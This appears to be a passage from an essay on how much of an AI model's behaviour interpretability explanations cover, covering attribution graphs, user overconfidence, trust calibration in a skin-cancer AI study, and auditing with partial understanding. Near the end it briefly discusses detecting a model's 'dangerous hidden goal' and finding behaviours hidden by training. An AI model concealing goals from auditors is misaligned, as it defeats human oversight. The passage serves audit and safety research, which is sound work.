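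The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, a rough figure that depends on their judgement and choice of prompts. It also measures only the share of situations covered. Lindsey and colleagues say that even in the successful cases, their discoveries captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Where the features failed to reproduce the model's activity, the graphs had "error nodes" that nobody could interpret. The graphs also took the model's attention as given without explaining it.

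*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the graphs were useless for many prompts because they didn't explain attention. One prompt mentioned visiting "Aunt Sally" and ended with the word "Aunt". The original graph showed that the model answered "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended to that word. With a new method, Kamath and colleagues found that some of the model's attention relied on information marking a word as the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed that information, the model guessed common aunts' names instead.

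Kamath and colleagues didn't estimate how many more prompts they could now explain with the graphs, and they still ran into error nodes. For example, they could show that the model chose an answer in a history quiz by attending to the option it had marked as correct, but they couldn't fully show how it had identified that option. Other groups have applied attribution graphs to other models, and Neuronpedia, an interpretability research platform, describes the resulting graphs as generally sensible, with some missing pieces and uninterpretable components.

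*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports a much higher figure. Patel and colleagues had a language model sort a graph's features into groups, which researchers otherwise do by hand. On 100 prompts about capitals, like the one about Dallas, the model found the intermediate step in 97. This result doesn't update the earlier figure of a quarter, because all of the prompts were of one type that researchers already knew how to explain, and finding one expected step is easier than giving a satisfying account of an answer. The more important advance may be that researchers can look at more situations. Patel and colleagues also annotated 1,000 graphs for Wikipedia text automatically and had a language model pick out the interesting ones for people to review.

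Cammarata is more optimistic, writing that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. But a model's behaviour usually depends on many neurons together. If researchers understood 90% of neurons, and a behaviour depended on ten picked at random, they would have about a 35% chance of understanding all ten. They would also have to know how the ten work together.

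### Overestimating one's own understanding

People often don't know about the gaps in their understanding, which makes those gaps more dangerous. Psychologists have found that many people think they know how everyday objects such as zips work until someone asks them to explain. Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021). They gave SHAP scores for individual predictions to 40 people in a moderated study and to 107 crowd workers, who had to work out how the model behaved in general. Participants rated their understanding lower after the researchers had examined it. Waterschoot and Tintarev saw a similar drop after their test.

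One possible remedy is to tell people about a system's limits before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tried this with 418 British adults and an AI that looks for skin cancer. Each participant saw 15 pictures of skin lesions, each with the AI's melanoma score, a heatmap, and a reliability score. The reliability score measured how closely the picture resembled the training data, so it directly indicated coverage.

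Participants got one of five introductions. The shortest contained no example predictions, and the others showed confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. The fullest also showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's prediction. For each picture, participants then rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy. The researchers compared these ratings with six measures of the AI's actual performance.

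The warning had a small effect. Compared with the shortest introduction, it significantly changed how closely people's trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance on three of the six measures, and how closely their accuracy estimates matched it on four. It made no significant difference to scores on a general trust questionnaire once the analysis controlled for people's prior tendency to trust AI. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident didn't matter either.

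Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what the introduction told them. People saw one of five sets of 15 pictures, and the AI did better on some sets than on others. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how well people's trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance, and the introduction explained only about another 3%.

Some of this difference is probably an artefact. Suppose everyone reported 70% trust whatever they saw. People whose AI was right 70% of the time would appear perfectly calibrated, and people whose AI was right 50% of the time would be 20 points off. The set of pictures would explain all of the variation in calibration, even though it hadn't affected anyone's trust. The set explained about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introduction explained about another 5%, so the two had similar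 effects.

Participants also didn't become detectably better calibrated over the 15 pictures. This is only weak evidence that experience doesn't help, because the researchers couldn't get a reliable statistical model of calibration over time. They also didn't tell participants the correct diagnoses, and in earlier experiments people adjusted to an adviser's quality only when they learned the right answers. The study measured ratings, not decisions, so it doesn't show whether the warning would have changed what people did about a suspicious mole.

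### What partial understanding can support

Some conclusions need very little coverage. If a faithful explanation shows that the triage model ranked one patient by ward, the hospital has found a fault, even if people understand little about the rest of the system. The hospital needs far more coverage to conclude that the model never ranks patients by ward.

If an auditor examines 300 randomly chosen rankings and finds that none of them depended on the ward, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of rankings do, at least for similar patients. But this assumes that the explanations work in all 300 cases. If they work in only 75, as the figure for attribution graphs might suggest, any of the other 225 rankings could have depended on the ward.

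Lindsey and colleagues likewise warn that if their methods found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only modest evidence that it was safe. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and uses a tool that would reveal such a goal 25% of the time if one exists. If the tool finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 16%. With a tool that would reveal the goal 95% of the time, it would fall to about 1%.

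Understanding one part of a system may also be of little help in predicting what happens when that part changes. In the Dallas example, the model had a direct link from Dallas to Austin as well as the route through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model used several routes in almost every prompt they studied, so blocking a known route to a harmful answer might leave another one open.

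Evidence that an explanation helps people also covers only some situations. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, the heatmap that worked best for huskies didn't help with foxes. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, nearest examples helped with ordinary photos but not with dog breeds.

Stumpf and colleagues want explanations for auditors to cover as many cases as possible. Auditors mostly ask about properties of the whole system, such as fairness, so Stumpf and colleagues consider explanations of the whole model the most helpful. Explanations of single decisions can still alert an auditor to a problem. For people trying to improve a model, the researchers think the quality of an explanation also depends on knowing where it would not hold.

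Other tasks need much less, as long as the explanations cover the cases that determine performance. In the example with 1,000 recommendations, explanations that were faithful in only 200 cases would allow perfect accuracy if those 200 included all of the AI's errors. That is better than the 95% accuracy possible with faithful explanations in 950 cases.

Partial understanding is often enough to investigate an AI's misbehaviour, because the investigator needs a good explanation of one episode, not of everything the model might do. Auditors can also concentrate on the parts of a model that have changed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in several models before and after extra training. This helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden in the models, without having to understand the neurons that stayed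 the same.

Decision support is harder because nobody knows in advance which recommendations are wrong. The hospital needs a warning sign it can see at the time, such as a patient unlike those in the training data. Suppose all 50 failed explanations occur where the AI is wrong, a warning flags 40 of them, and a senior nurse corrects those 40. The highest achievable accuracy would rise from 95% to 99%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many correct recommendations the warning also sends to the senior nurse.
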